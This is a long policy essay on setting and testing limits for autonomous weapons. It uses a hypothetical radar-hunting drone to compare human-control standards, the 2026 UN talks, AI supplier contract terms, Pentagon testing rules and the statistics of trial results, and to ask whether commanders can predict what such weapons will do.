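Another radar is on a lorry that drives out of Area K as the drone approaches. "In Area K" could refer to where the drone is, where the radar was when the drone found it, or where the radar is when the drone hits it. "For two hours" is similarly unclear, because a drone could begin its dive just before the deadline and strike just after it.

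Finally, a contractor loads a new signal library overnight, after the commander has approved the mission. The draft doesn't mention software, so the drone may now attack types of radar that the commander never considered.

The word "enemy" is a problem throughout, because a radar signal doesn't show who owns the radar. Both sides in Ukraine have used Soviet-designed radars of the same types. The phrase "at any time" is untrue of any diving drone, because it eventually gets too low to turn away.

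A repaired version is longer and duller:

1. **Target.** The signal must match radar type A or B in the drone's library. Before launch, intelligence staff must confirm that no friendly, neutral or civilian operator uses either type in or near Area K. The drone must keep receiving the signal until five seconds before impact.
2. **Area.** The radar's estimated position, with a 50-metre margin, must stay inside the mapped boundary of Area K until five seconds before impact.
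3. **Time.** The drone may not begin a dive later than 110 minutes after launch. It disarms itself at 120 minutes.
4. **Number.** This order covers one drone and one attack.
5. **Protected places.** The radar's estimated position must be more than 300 metres from every hospital, school, home and camp on the map. Staff must have checked the map within six hours before launch.
6. **Link.** The drone may begin a dive only if it has received the operator's signal within the past two seconds. If it loses the signal for two seconds during a dive, it pulls up, unless it is within five seconds of impact. After ten minutes without a signal, it ends its mission.
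7. **Abort.** The drone alerts the operator and sends a picture 15 seconds before it dives. The operator can stop the attack until five seconds before impact.
8. **Software.** The drone arms itself only if it is running flight software 7.1 and signal library 4.2.
9. **Anything else.** If the drone cannot confirm a condition that it has to check, it does not attack.

In the table below, "waits" means the drone goes back to circling and may attack later, and "aborts" means its mission is over and it disarms.

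| Situation | First draft | Repaired limit |
|---|---|---|
| Radar alone on a hilltop | Attacks | Attacks, unless the operator stops it |
| Radar 250 metres from a hospital fence | Depends on "nearby" | Waits |
| Jamming cuts the link for 12 minutes | Continues or goes home | Waits for ten minutes, then aborts |
| Radar switches off 12 seconds before impact | Unclear | Pulls up and waits |
| Radar leaves Area K 10 seconds before impact | Depends on "in" | Pulls up and waits |
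| Contractor loads a new signal library | Attacks | Aborts before launch |

With these repairs, an enemy who parks a jammer beside the radar can keep this drone away indefinitely, which is what worries Horowitz about a war in the Pacific. The commander could instead let the drone attack without a link for the whole two hours, as long as it met the other conditions, but nobody could then call off an attack while the link was down. People disagree about whether that is acceptable policy, whereas the unclear meaning of "nearby" was only a drafting mistake.

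### The clinic that is not on the map

A common objection is that no list can foresee every situation, and the repaired limit does have a gap. Suppose staff check the map six hours before launch, and two hours later medics set up a field clinic 100 metres from the hilltop radar. Every condition the drone can check is met, so it attacks unless the operator notices the tents in a picture during the roughly half a minute between the alert and the last moment to stop it.

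The ninth condition doesn't help here, because the drone can't detect an error in the map. The condition covers only surprises that the drone can detect, such as a failure of satellite navigation, and in those cases the drone doesn't attack.

The best reply to the objection is that people can confine the weapon to conditions they have already examined. The staff could restrict the drone to a stretch of empty desert, check the area an hour before launch and shorten the mission to 30 minutes. The drone would then be much less likely to encounter a new clinic, though it still could. Singapore's delegate made the related point that the law requires people to assess a weapon's expected effects but not to predict them perfectly.

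DiNapoli's argument supports this reply. He thinks people can control a system by setting bounds in advance and testing whether it stays within them, even if nobody can trace its inner workings. He compares this to Johannes Kepler's accurate description of the planets' motion, which came long before Isaac Newton explained it. The analogy is helpful, but it makes weapons testing look easier than it is, because an enemy, unlike a planet, can change its behaviour to mislead, for example by altering a radar's signal or moving the radar next to a clinic.

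Confinement therefore works well where conditions are stable and people can check them. In a crowded town, a map of where people are might be wrong within minutes, and staff who took the expiry time seriously could delegate almost nothing. The Patriot's designers instead gave it criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado aircraft over Kuwait happened to meet them. How to show that a weapon stays within its limit is a question for testing.

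### Rival standards applied to the drone

A rule that a human must be *in* the loop would forbid the radar drone even when its link works, because the operator can veto an attack but doesn't have to approve it. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop using the loop as a test at all. He gives four reasons:

- People can draw the loop wherever they like. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering, but only on the loop if it covers nothing but speed and distance.
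- The loop sets no standard for what the human contributes. Somebody who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on would count.
- It hides the people who designed and tested the system. When the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy first blamed the crew, but accident investigators found that the design of the touch-screen steering had made the crew's mistakes more likely.
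- It starts from the machine and then looks for a place to put the human.

DiNapoli nevertheless argues for "meaningful human control", a phrase his government rejects. He defines control as generally meaningful if a human can "understand and shape" the system's outcomes. People can do this as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. He compares this to a father who lets his own child, whom he has taught well, walk ahead to the road but stays within reach of a neighbour's child.

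This would permit the radar drone, and probably also a version that attacks without a link if its makers had tested it thoroughly enough. The weakness is that DiNapoli doesn't specify how many tests would make up for losing the operator's veto, and a programme manager with a deadline may settle for fewer than a sceptic would.

His approach does help assign blame. He imagines a drone that is sent to attack a man in a blue hat but kills a civilian instead. If the description was too broad, the people who wrote it are mainly responsible, but if the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, its developers may be responsible. Investigators could make the same distinction with the radar limit by asking whether 300 metres was too short or whether the drone had measured it wrongly.

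Other supporters of meaningful human control ask for more. DiNapoli compares four definitions, and three of them require the ability to intervene. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of researchers, proposed the strictest in 2014. It requires a commander to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate about the target and a means of rapidly stopping the attack. Fifteen seconds' notice and a picture would be very unlikely to satisfy it. The definition that doesn't require the ability to intervene, proposed by Horowitz and Paul Scharre in 2015, asks for informed decisions, enough information to judge that the attack is lawful, and proper testing and training.

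DiNapoli objects that a duty to be able to intervene conflicts with what states already do, and the ICRC seems to have moved somewhat towards his view. In 2017 it listed human supervision and the ability to intervene among its requirements. In September 2026 its delegate told the UN group that people must control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them, but that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Since the ICRC names military radars as suitable targets, the repaired limit fits its position fairly well.

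The American standard of "appropriate human judgment" would allow both versions of the drone after senior review. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American delegates make three arguments against a fixed threshold: existing law requires human judgment where it matters, a fixed standard would put forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it, and people remain responsible anyway. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

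The same article states that American policy requires commanders and operators to be able to override a system when necessary. The directive requires a way to stop an attack only for operator-supervised weapons, so a reader of the article could wrongly conclude that the US would forbid the drone from attacking without a link.

*Meaningful human command* is the newest of these ideas. In their paper of that name, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "control" assumes simple machines and a commander who micromanages them. They start from mission command, an approach that goes back to the Prussian army and that many Western armies say they follow. The commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and the desired result, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. They use Australian doctrine, which treats command as responsibility, authority,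 decision-making, leadership and accountability, and control more narrowly as carrying out orders.

For the radar drone, the commander might order, "Keep the valley safe for helicopters until four o'clock, and take no risks with the hospital." The drone would choose when and what to attack. This would permit both versions. The nine conditions would serve as the rules and constraints that mission command also includes.

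A good lieutenant would understand why the hospital matters and apply the same reasoning to a clinic that nobody had mentioned, but the drone has only a distance and a map. Hepworth and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they assess whether machines can meet the principles of mission command and answer "Yes and No" to several of them. Until machines can share a commander's understanding, commanders have to rely mostly on the written constraints, which makes "command" less different from "control" than the new name suggests.

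| Approach | Drone with a working link | Drone that may attack without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Forbids | Forbids |
| Committee for Robot Arms Control (2014) | Probably forbids | Forbids |
| ICRC (2026) | Probably permits | Doubtful |
| Horowitz and Scharre (2015) | Permits, if the operator is informed and trained | Probably permits |
| DiNapoli | Permits | Permits with more testing |
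| American policy | Permits after senior review | Permits after senior review |
| Meaningful human command | Permits | Probably permits |

These verdicts are inferences from general statements, and holders of each view might disagree with them. The verdict attributed to the ICRC on a drone without a link is doubtful because the ICRC wants to keep the UN draft's practical measures. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wants to keep these measures, and it lists the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon as one of them. A timer that disarms the drone might meet that requirement, or a person might have to be able to send the command.

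### What the UN group agreed in September 2026

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. For some time its draft had required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had asked countries what this meant in practice, including whether people could exercise such control before the system selects and engages a target. Controlling the radar drone this way would mean relying on the written limit alone.

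At the final session, the chair proposed changing the phrase to "control and human judgment". In the new wording, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over the weapon. The British delegate said that human mechanisms were only one part of the control that the law may require. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human, and Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to apply to both nouns. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

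The new order may also have made the text easier to accept for the United States, which had refused "human control" in March. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. When the chair presented the report in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a requirement of "control and human judgment" and measures to implement it.

Countries disagreed about whether those measures, which include limits on targets, area and time, were compulsory. Bangladesh's delegate warned that wording such as "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional. The ICRC said that every measure was necessary, though the details would vary. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, so on its reading a commander could leave some of the eight variables blank and still comply.

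The group made more progress on what counts as an autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put on record on the last day that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. The description excludes weapons that attack a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation, but only if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined that group. A weapon that selects its own targets from a class is not excluded.

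This would put the radar drone firmly among autonomous weapons. It also avoids the overlap between the American definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and required no constant human control. Russia said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The Lieber Institute article *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons* judges that the report does little more than restate existing law. The group's 2023 report had already said that states should limit target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal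 autonomous weapons systems*.

The treaty's members then met in Geneva for their Review Conference, which ended on 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a set of rules. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Decisions under the treaty need consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

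ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing itself to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". For a commander planning an attack next month, national policy and the existing law of war still determine which conditions the staff must write down.

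### Contract terms for AI models

Companies that supply AI to a military can also try to set limits through their contracts. According to the Lieber Institute's article on the American position, the Pentagon resisted extra contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, and insisted on access for "any lawful use". The agreement OpenAI then reached referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

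Both sides have reasonable arguments. A military can object to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it may carry out, particularly if the supplier could change its mind during a war. The supplier can reply that it knows where its model fails, and that legality is a weak standard for software that nobody has tested for the job.

Unlike the other kind of restriction, a ban on using a model in fully autonomous weapons keeps roughly the same meaning whatever the Pentagon decides later, although the parties could still argue about what "fully" means. If such a model picked the radars, the ban would clearly cover a drone that attacks without a link to its operator, but it might not cover one that gives its operator 15 seconds to veto the attack.

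A clause that instead forbids autonomous use only where policy requires human control would have little effect, because policy seldom requires it. Under Directive 3000.09, a commander can exercise the required judgment before launch, and the clearest American rule requiring a human in the loop concerns nuclear weapons.

Such a clause would therefore permit both versions of the radar drone once officials had approved it. "Any lawful use" would permit it too, provided the attacks complied with the law of war, because that law does not require a person to approve each attack. Under the first clause, though, if the Pentagon broke its own policy, it would presumably also break the contract, which might give the company grounds to object or withdraw.

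The clause could also become stricter or weaker without renegotiation, unless the contract specified which version of the policy applied. If the Pentagon's revised directive interprets "controllable" in President Trump's June memorandum as requiring the ability to intervene during an attack, the clause would forbid the drone from attacking without a link. Under a looser interpretation, the clause would forbid very little. Because the Pentagon alone writes the policy, it would largely control what its supplier's restriction means.

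These terms may matter less for weapons than the dispute suggests, at least for now. There is no public sign that large AI models run American autonomous weapons, and Claude's reported work in Iran was inside Maven, where people approved the strikes. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not obviously have applied there, even if the staff had accepted every recommendation. To cover such use, a contract would need terms for decision-support systems that specify, for example, how recent the intelligence behind a recommended target must be and who must check it before a strike.

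## Testing the weapon and testing the commander's understanding

A written limit, whether in a commander's order or a supplier's contract, is useful only if the weapon keeps to it and the commander knows what it allows. These two conditions need separate tests. In a limit test, testers put the weapon into many situations and record whether it ever attacks when it should have stopped or asked. They then need a prediction test, which involves showing a commander similar situations and recording whether the commander can predict what the weapon will do.

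A weapon can pass its test even if its commander misunderstands what it will do. Suppose an order lets a radar-hunting drone attack for two hours without a radio link. The link drops, the commander assumes the drone is flying home, and a platoon goes to capture the enemy radar. The drone then attacks the radar with the platoon standing beside it. The order allowed this attack, but the Department of Defense would presumably call it an "unintended engagement", which its directive defines as force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The directive's guidelines exist largely to prevent such engagements, and testing only the software would miss those caused by a commander's misunderstanding.

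### The Pentagon's testing rules

Under the directive, every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must go through developmental testing, while engineers are still building it, and operational testing, in which troops use it in realistic conditions. Engineers must also verify the software (check that it meets its specification) and validate it (check that it does what its users need). These duties apply however the military buys the weapon, including through fast-track routes. Testers must also look for emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed but which arises from how a system's parts interact.

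The directive sets no maximum rate of violations. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Under its glossary, unintended engagements need only fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which does not mean never engaging a target. This qualification is sensible, because a drone that never attacked would pass any test of whether it stayed within its limits. Testers need to count the permitted targets a weapon ignored as well as the forbidden ones it attacked.

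The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (December 2024) gives more detail on software that learns from data. Developers train the software on one set of examples and tune it on another. They share a third set with the testers, who also keep a separate set hidden from the developers so that they can't train the software to pass it. The hidden set must resemble real operations and include unfamiliar examples. Testers must also try the software on the hardware it will use in service, since engineers may have to compress the model to fit a weapon's small computer.

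The 2024 text does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The department planned to add both once it had mature procedures for testing them. A drone that learned its search tactics by trial and error would still have to meet the directive's requirements, but its testers would have less guidance on how to show that it does.

A different Pentagon office, which handles developmental testing, issued two guidebooks in 2025. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), published in February, includes calibrated trust and emergent behaviour in what should be tested during development, partly to avoid costly rework later. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in September, covers systems that run with little or no involvement from human operators.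 Guidance on testing these weapons has kept growing, even though the office that checks operational tests has shrunk.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The military services run the tests, and the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether those tests are good enough. The office, which Congress created in 1983, approves test plans for major programmes and others on its oversight list. It also issued the 2024 manual.

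In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The office had employed 94 people, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the fielding of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

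*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

A U.S. Senate (2026) letter to Hegseth, from critics of the cuts on both armed services committees, gives more of GAO's figures. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 (126 is higher than 82 because it counts posts rather than people), and the oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173. The office therefore went from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly six. GAO attributes the shorter list to several factors, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. Hegseth's order also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that manages the department's raw test data. For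 about two months, the office's staff had trouble overseeing programmes because they could not reach that data.

None of these figures is specific to autonomous weapons, and the services must test those weapons whether or not the office oversees them. But the directive gives the office some work that no one else is obviously placed to do. The office judges whether weapons under its oversight have met the testing standards, and it orders the further tests a weapon needs when an update adds a new operating state. Cheap drones may be especially likely to escape its oversight if the military buys them through the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the oversight list.

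Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. As of May 2026, it had not sent Congress a required report on how the cuts affected testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By the end of July, its unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website.

### What 300 clean trials show

Even if the testers do everything the manual asks, a drone that gets through 300 trials without breaking its limit may still break it occasionally. A drone that breaks its limit an average of once in a thousand trials would have about a three-in-four chance of passing all 300.

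Call the true violation rate *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1 percent, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. Any higher rate would make a clean run even less likely, so testers who see one can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no more than about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same answer:

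| Trials with no violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single violation in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

Even a one percent error rate can matter, because a weapon in service can meet a great many situations. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on about one in 20,000 coalition sorties. If testers had flown 300 friendly aircraft past the batteries in the same conditions, they would have had a better than 98 percent chance of seeing no errors. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below one in 20,000, they would have needed about 60,000 flights without an error.

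A trial tests whether the drone obeys a limit only if the limit forbids the attack. When an enemy radar stands alone on a hilltop and every condition is met, the drone is allowed to attack, so the trial doesn't test the limit. If 250 of the 300 trials were like this, only 50 tested the limit, and the upper bound on the rate of wrongful attacks rises from 1 percent to nearly 6 percent. The most informative trials are close calls, such as a radar 290 metres from a hospital fence when the limit requires more than 300.

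The trials must also be independent. Ten flights over one valley in the same weather may well turn out alike. If the 300 flights are ten in each of 30 places, and all ten flights in a place give the same result, the testers have only 30 independent trials and a bound of 9.5 percent.

Even a well-designed set of trials supports the bound only for conditions like those tested. Three hundred trials without a failure in a desert give no bound for a town, or for a drone whose map leaves out a clinic. Simulations can supply thousands more trials, and the 2024 manual calls for them to cover rare and dangerous conditions. But a simulated radar behaves as its programmers expected a real one to, so the manual requires testers to validate the simulation too.

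Some parts of a limit need fewer trials. Engineers can read the code that disarms a drone after 120 minutes and confirm that it will do so unless the clock fails. Software that recognises tanks in camera images has no written rules to read, so engineers can't check it this way. Measuring how often it recognises a tank correctly isn't enough either. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a component may not match how well the system performs in operations. A drone could recognise nearly every tank and still break its limit by misjudging where the boundary is.

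### Retraining and approval

The 300 trials are evidence about one version of the software. When developers retrain a model on new images, they can change many of the numbers inside it, so a fix for one mistake may cause another. Even training twice on the same data can produce different models, according to the 2024 manual. Testers therefore repeat old trials on the new version, which is called regression testing. The manual requires their plans to specify how often developers retrain the models and what testing follows.

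Repeating every trial after each update quickly becomes expensive. A unit that updated its drones weekly would need 15,600 trials a year to establish a separate 1 percent bound for each version.

Senior review would have the same problem if officials had to repeat it after every retraining. In his 2022 CSIS paper, Allen proposes that senior officials approve the update process instead of each update. They would judge how developers produce new training data and how testers decide whether an update is reliable enough. They would also list in advance the new features that would trigger another review. Allen compares this to how regulators handle software updates in cars.

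The 2023 directive requires another review only when a weapon changes substantially, which can include changes to its missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures as well as its algorithms. The directive doesn't define "substantially" or describe an approved update process, though officials could probably write such a process into the terms of an approval.

Allen's proposal makes good use of senior officials' time by having them judge whether a test procedure would catch a bad model, since they cannot usefully inspect a new model every week. The procedure would need a safeguard against repeated attempts. Suppose a contractor produces ten versions of the software, each of which would break the limit in 1 percent of trials, and puts every version through 300 trials. Each version has only a 4.9 percent chance of completing its trials without breaking the limit, but the chance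 that at least one of the ten does so is about 40 percent. If the contractor then fields whichever version passed, the result is much weaker evidence of that version's reliability than it seems. To prevent this, the approval could require a fresh set of trials for the version that passed.

A software update can also make a commander's knowledge outdated. Suppose the old version required the operator's approval before attacking a moving radar, while the new version attacks without it. Both versions may be within the written limit, but a commander trained on the old one will still expect the operator to approve the attack.

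### Forty situations

The Pentagon's 2024 manual already requires testers to evaluate how far the user can "predict and interpret" a system's actions, including when the system leaves the conditions in which it should perform well. They must also evaluate whether the user can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. The manual does not prescribe a method or a pass mark. Testers could take "the user" to mean only the operator, although the commander who approves the mission also needs to know what the weapon will do.

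One workable design uses 40 situations, on paper or in a simulator. The testers first run the drone's software on a larger number and record what it does, then keep 20 in which the drone attacks without asking and 20 in which it stops and asks the operator. They should run the version the unit will use rather than rely on the handbook, which may be out of date or wrong. For each situation, the commander receives the information available in a real operation, such as the order, the map, the operating mode and the state of the radio link, and then predicts whether the drone will attack or ask.

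Some of the situations should come in pairs that differ in a single fact. For example, a lorry carrying a radar could be just inside the boundary in both situations, but parked in one and moving in the other. If the drone attacks the parked lorry but asks about the moving one, a commander who gives the same answer for both has probably missed the rule about movement.

Testers should separately count two kinds of mistake a commander can make. The first is expecting the drone to ask before it attacks when it will attack without asking. The commander may then send people into the area, counting on a chance to call off the attack. The second is expecting the drone to attack when it will ask first. Helicopters may then set off while the drone is still circling over a working radar, waiting for an answer.

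These invented results for two commanders show why the total isn't enough:

| | Commander A | Commander B |
|---|---|---|
| Drone attacks, commander expected an attack | 14 | 20 |
| Drone attacks, commander expected a question | 6 | 0 |
| Drone asks, commander expected a question | 20 | 14 |
| Drone asks, commander expected an attack | 0 | 6 |
| Overall score | 34 of 40 (85%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |

Both commanders score 85 percent, but 30 percent of the drone's attacks would take Commander A by surprise. Suppose also that the radio link had failed in all six of the situations that A got wrong, and in none of the other attacks. A's mistakes would then probably come from one false belief, that the drone never attacks without a link. An instructor could quickly correct this belief. But if nobody looked beyond the total score, A might still hold it in a war where the enemy jams most links.

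The results also depend on the mix of situations. Half of the test situations end in an attack, but in a real operation the drone might attack without asking nine times out of ten. With the same error rates for each type of situation, A would then be wrong 27 percent of the time and B 3 percent.

Commander A's mistake is more dangerous with a drone operating near friendly troops or civilians. Commander B's could be worse with a gun defending a ship against missiles, because a crew that expects the gun to fire by itself may not notice when it needs authorization.

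With only 20 situations of each kind, a commander who correctly predicts all 20 attacks could still be wrong about as many as 14 percent of similar ones, by the same arithmetic as in the limit test. More situations would narrow this range. Testing more officers would also show how common a mistake is, but officers who attended the same briefing may all have picked up the same false belief, so the test should include officers from several units.

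### What Army researchers recorded

US Army researchers have studied soldiers as they used armed robots and drones, which is closer to the right setting for a prediction test than the West Point experiment was. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events with 114 soldiers in total, mostly infantry. They did the work for a centre that the Pentagon set up in 2023 to develop ways of measuring calibrated trust.

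| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop war game | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with those expected by 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched live fire, handled four kinds of drone and heard how they fail |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained with new systems and fought mock battles by day and night |
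| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18) or trained with a robot's gun (6) |

The soldiers filled in trust questionnaires at these events, in several cases both before and after training. In the virtual environment, the researchers also measured how well the soldiers performed and how much they relied on the equipment. For one set of exercises, the researchers spent a month with the troops. They put audio recorders on commanders and operators, and body cameras on the operators.

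The questionnaire did not work as well as the researchers had hoped. It included questions about whether soldiers would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy". When the researchers analysed which answers tended to go together, they found four groupings, one of which they called odd. They concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly, perhaps because some items were confusing or combined two questions.

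At the live-fire event, Mezzacappa and colleagues divided the 18 drone users into three groups whose drones performed with different degrees of success. Comparing the groups could show whether trust follows performance, but the paper gives no result, and the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. They also do not report any comparison between what soldiers expected a weapon to do and what it did. Measuring trust would not replace that comparison, because a soldier can trust a reliable drone the right amount and still not know when it will attack without requesting approval.

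The recordings may be more useful. If a commander said on tape that the drone would check with the operator first, and the drone's log survived, a researcher could find out whether the commander was right. The researchers had not finished analyzing the recordings when the paper came out. It is also unclear how often any of these weapons selected a target by itself, because the researchers describe them as having "potential autonomous capabilities". If a soldier was steering the drone and choosing when to drop its load, the software made no decision for the commander to predict.

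### Stress and deception

A commander who predicts a drone's behavior well in a quiet test room may predict it poorly in battle, where there is less time to think and the enemy may be trying to fool the drone. The Vincennes shootdown supports this concern, because operators under pressure gave reports that contradicted the data available on their own consoles.

The objection applies more to good scores than to bad ones. A commander who doesn't know in a classroom that the drone can attack without a link is unlikely to work it out under fire. A classroom test is therefore an easy way to find gaps in a commander's understanding, though it can't show that the commander is ready for combat.

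Live force-on-force exercises can add some of the missing pressure, because tired troops face an opposing unit that is trying to win. An umpire could ask the commander at unannounced moments what the drone will do in the next minute, then compare the answer with the drone's log. If the same officer had already taken the classroom test, the difference between the two scores would give a rough idea of how much the pressure mattered. The umpire would have to keep the questions short, because each interruption gives the commander a moment to think.

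Deception is a particular problem for the limit test because an enemy does not choose situations at random. Suppose a drone breaks its limit only when a certain kind of decoy transmits beside a phone mast, which happens in one situation out of 500. Three hundred random trials would miss the fault about 55 percent of the time, but an enemy who discovered it could recreate the situation every day.

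The directive requires tests against adversaries who adapt, and one way to meet this requirement is to have an opposing team try to make the drone break its limit. Such a team is more likely than random trials to find the decoy and the phone mast. However, it can try only the tricks it thinks of, and range safety rules may forbid some of them. Even if the team never succeeds, the test doesn't establish a 1 percent bound, because the team's attempts are not a random sample of the situations the drone will meet.

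Exercises are too short to produce many test cases. The force-on-force exercise in the Army research lasted three weeks, and a drone might face only a few difficult choices in that time. Records from actual operations could add more. The directive provides for collecting data from weapons in service when the test office directs it, and a unit could have commanders write in each mission plan, before launch, what the drone will do without requesting approval. Comparing those entries with the drones' logs would show how accurate commanders' predictions were against a real enemy, at least for drones that returned or transmitted their data.

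## Telling commanders, allies and adversaries where the limit lies

A prediction test can show that a commander misunderstands a weapon, but not where the misunderstanding came from. Few commanders will have read the software or even the directive. They rely on orders, training courses and screens. Different people produce these, and any one of the three can omit a condition.

### From the policy office to the screen

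If a brigade uses the version of the radar drone that may attack without a radio link, anyone working nearby needs to know that nobody can call the drone off once the link fails.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) doesn't settle whether a person must always be able to stop a weapon that uses AI. It allows autonomous weapons that no operator supervises, but it also adopts the department's AI principles, one of which calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A reader could take this as a promise that a person can always intervene, but a timer that disarms a drone might also satisfy the principle. The AGORA database, which republishes the directive, summarises it as requiring that humans be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, so someone who read only the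 summary would expect every autonomous weapon to have an abort button.

Staff officers then write the order and the rules of engagement. If they write that "the operator may abort", this is true only until jamming cuts the link. A change to the rules may also fail to reach the software. If the commander tightens the rules at noon, pilots can obey within minutes, but a drone that took off at 11.30 and has lost its link will keep following the old ones.

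Training should fill these gaps. The directive requires the armed services to review that training periodically and to certify that operators have received it. It does not require the same certification for commanders, although American policy relies heavily on their judgment before launch.

People also change jobs before they become proficient, as Hawley found with Patriot crews. The November memo that Vincent obtained gave Pentagon planners until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics. Soldiers who spend years in one speciality would have more time to learn a weapon's exceptions, but this would be of little help to a commander from another branch who has the drones for one campaign.

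The screen is the last chance to correct a false belief. It shows who does what, and the directive also requires it to give "transparent feedback on system status." But only trained operators have to be able to understand it, and the commander may be in another building.

Showing the mode may not be enough either. The Patriot director who apparently lost track of his batteries' mode in 2003 needed to know what his next order would do. He would have had to work that out under pressure if his screen had shown only the word "automatic", but not if it had warned him that readying a launcher would fire a missile. The drone's screen could likewise replace "link lost" with "link lost: drone may attack until 16:00 and cannot be recalled". Designers would have to save such warnings for the few actions where a mistake could kill someone, because crews may stop reading messages that appear constantly.

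### A flow chart, a working group and a handbook

The Pentagon's remedies in 2023 were mainly changes to the policy text. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a full-page flow chart that officials can use to determine whether a weapon needs senior review. It also created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which brings together policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI officials with members of the Joint Staff. Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old directive hadn't made clear how to start a review or whom to talk to. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the new version would signal to commanders and project managers that they could proceed, because they could see which criteria they had to satisfy.

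Some of the chart's terms are open to interpretation, though. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment are exempt from senior review, and Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" was "doing a ton of work" there. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, which count as equipment but usually have people inside, it could fight them without senior officials having reviewed the cannon.

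The working group could help with such cases. Under the directive, the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies can ask it for advice on whether a weapon needs review. That list does not include the regional commanders, who must prevent unapproved uses, or the planned Autonomous Warfare Command.

Both remedies help officials decide whether a weapon needs approval, but knowing what the weapon will do is a separate problem. A commander could follow the chart correctly and still not know whether the drone will attack after losing its communications link.

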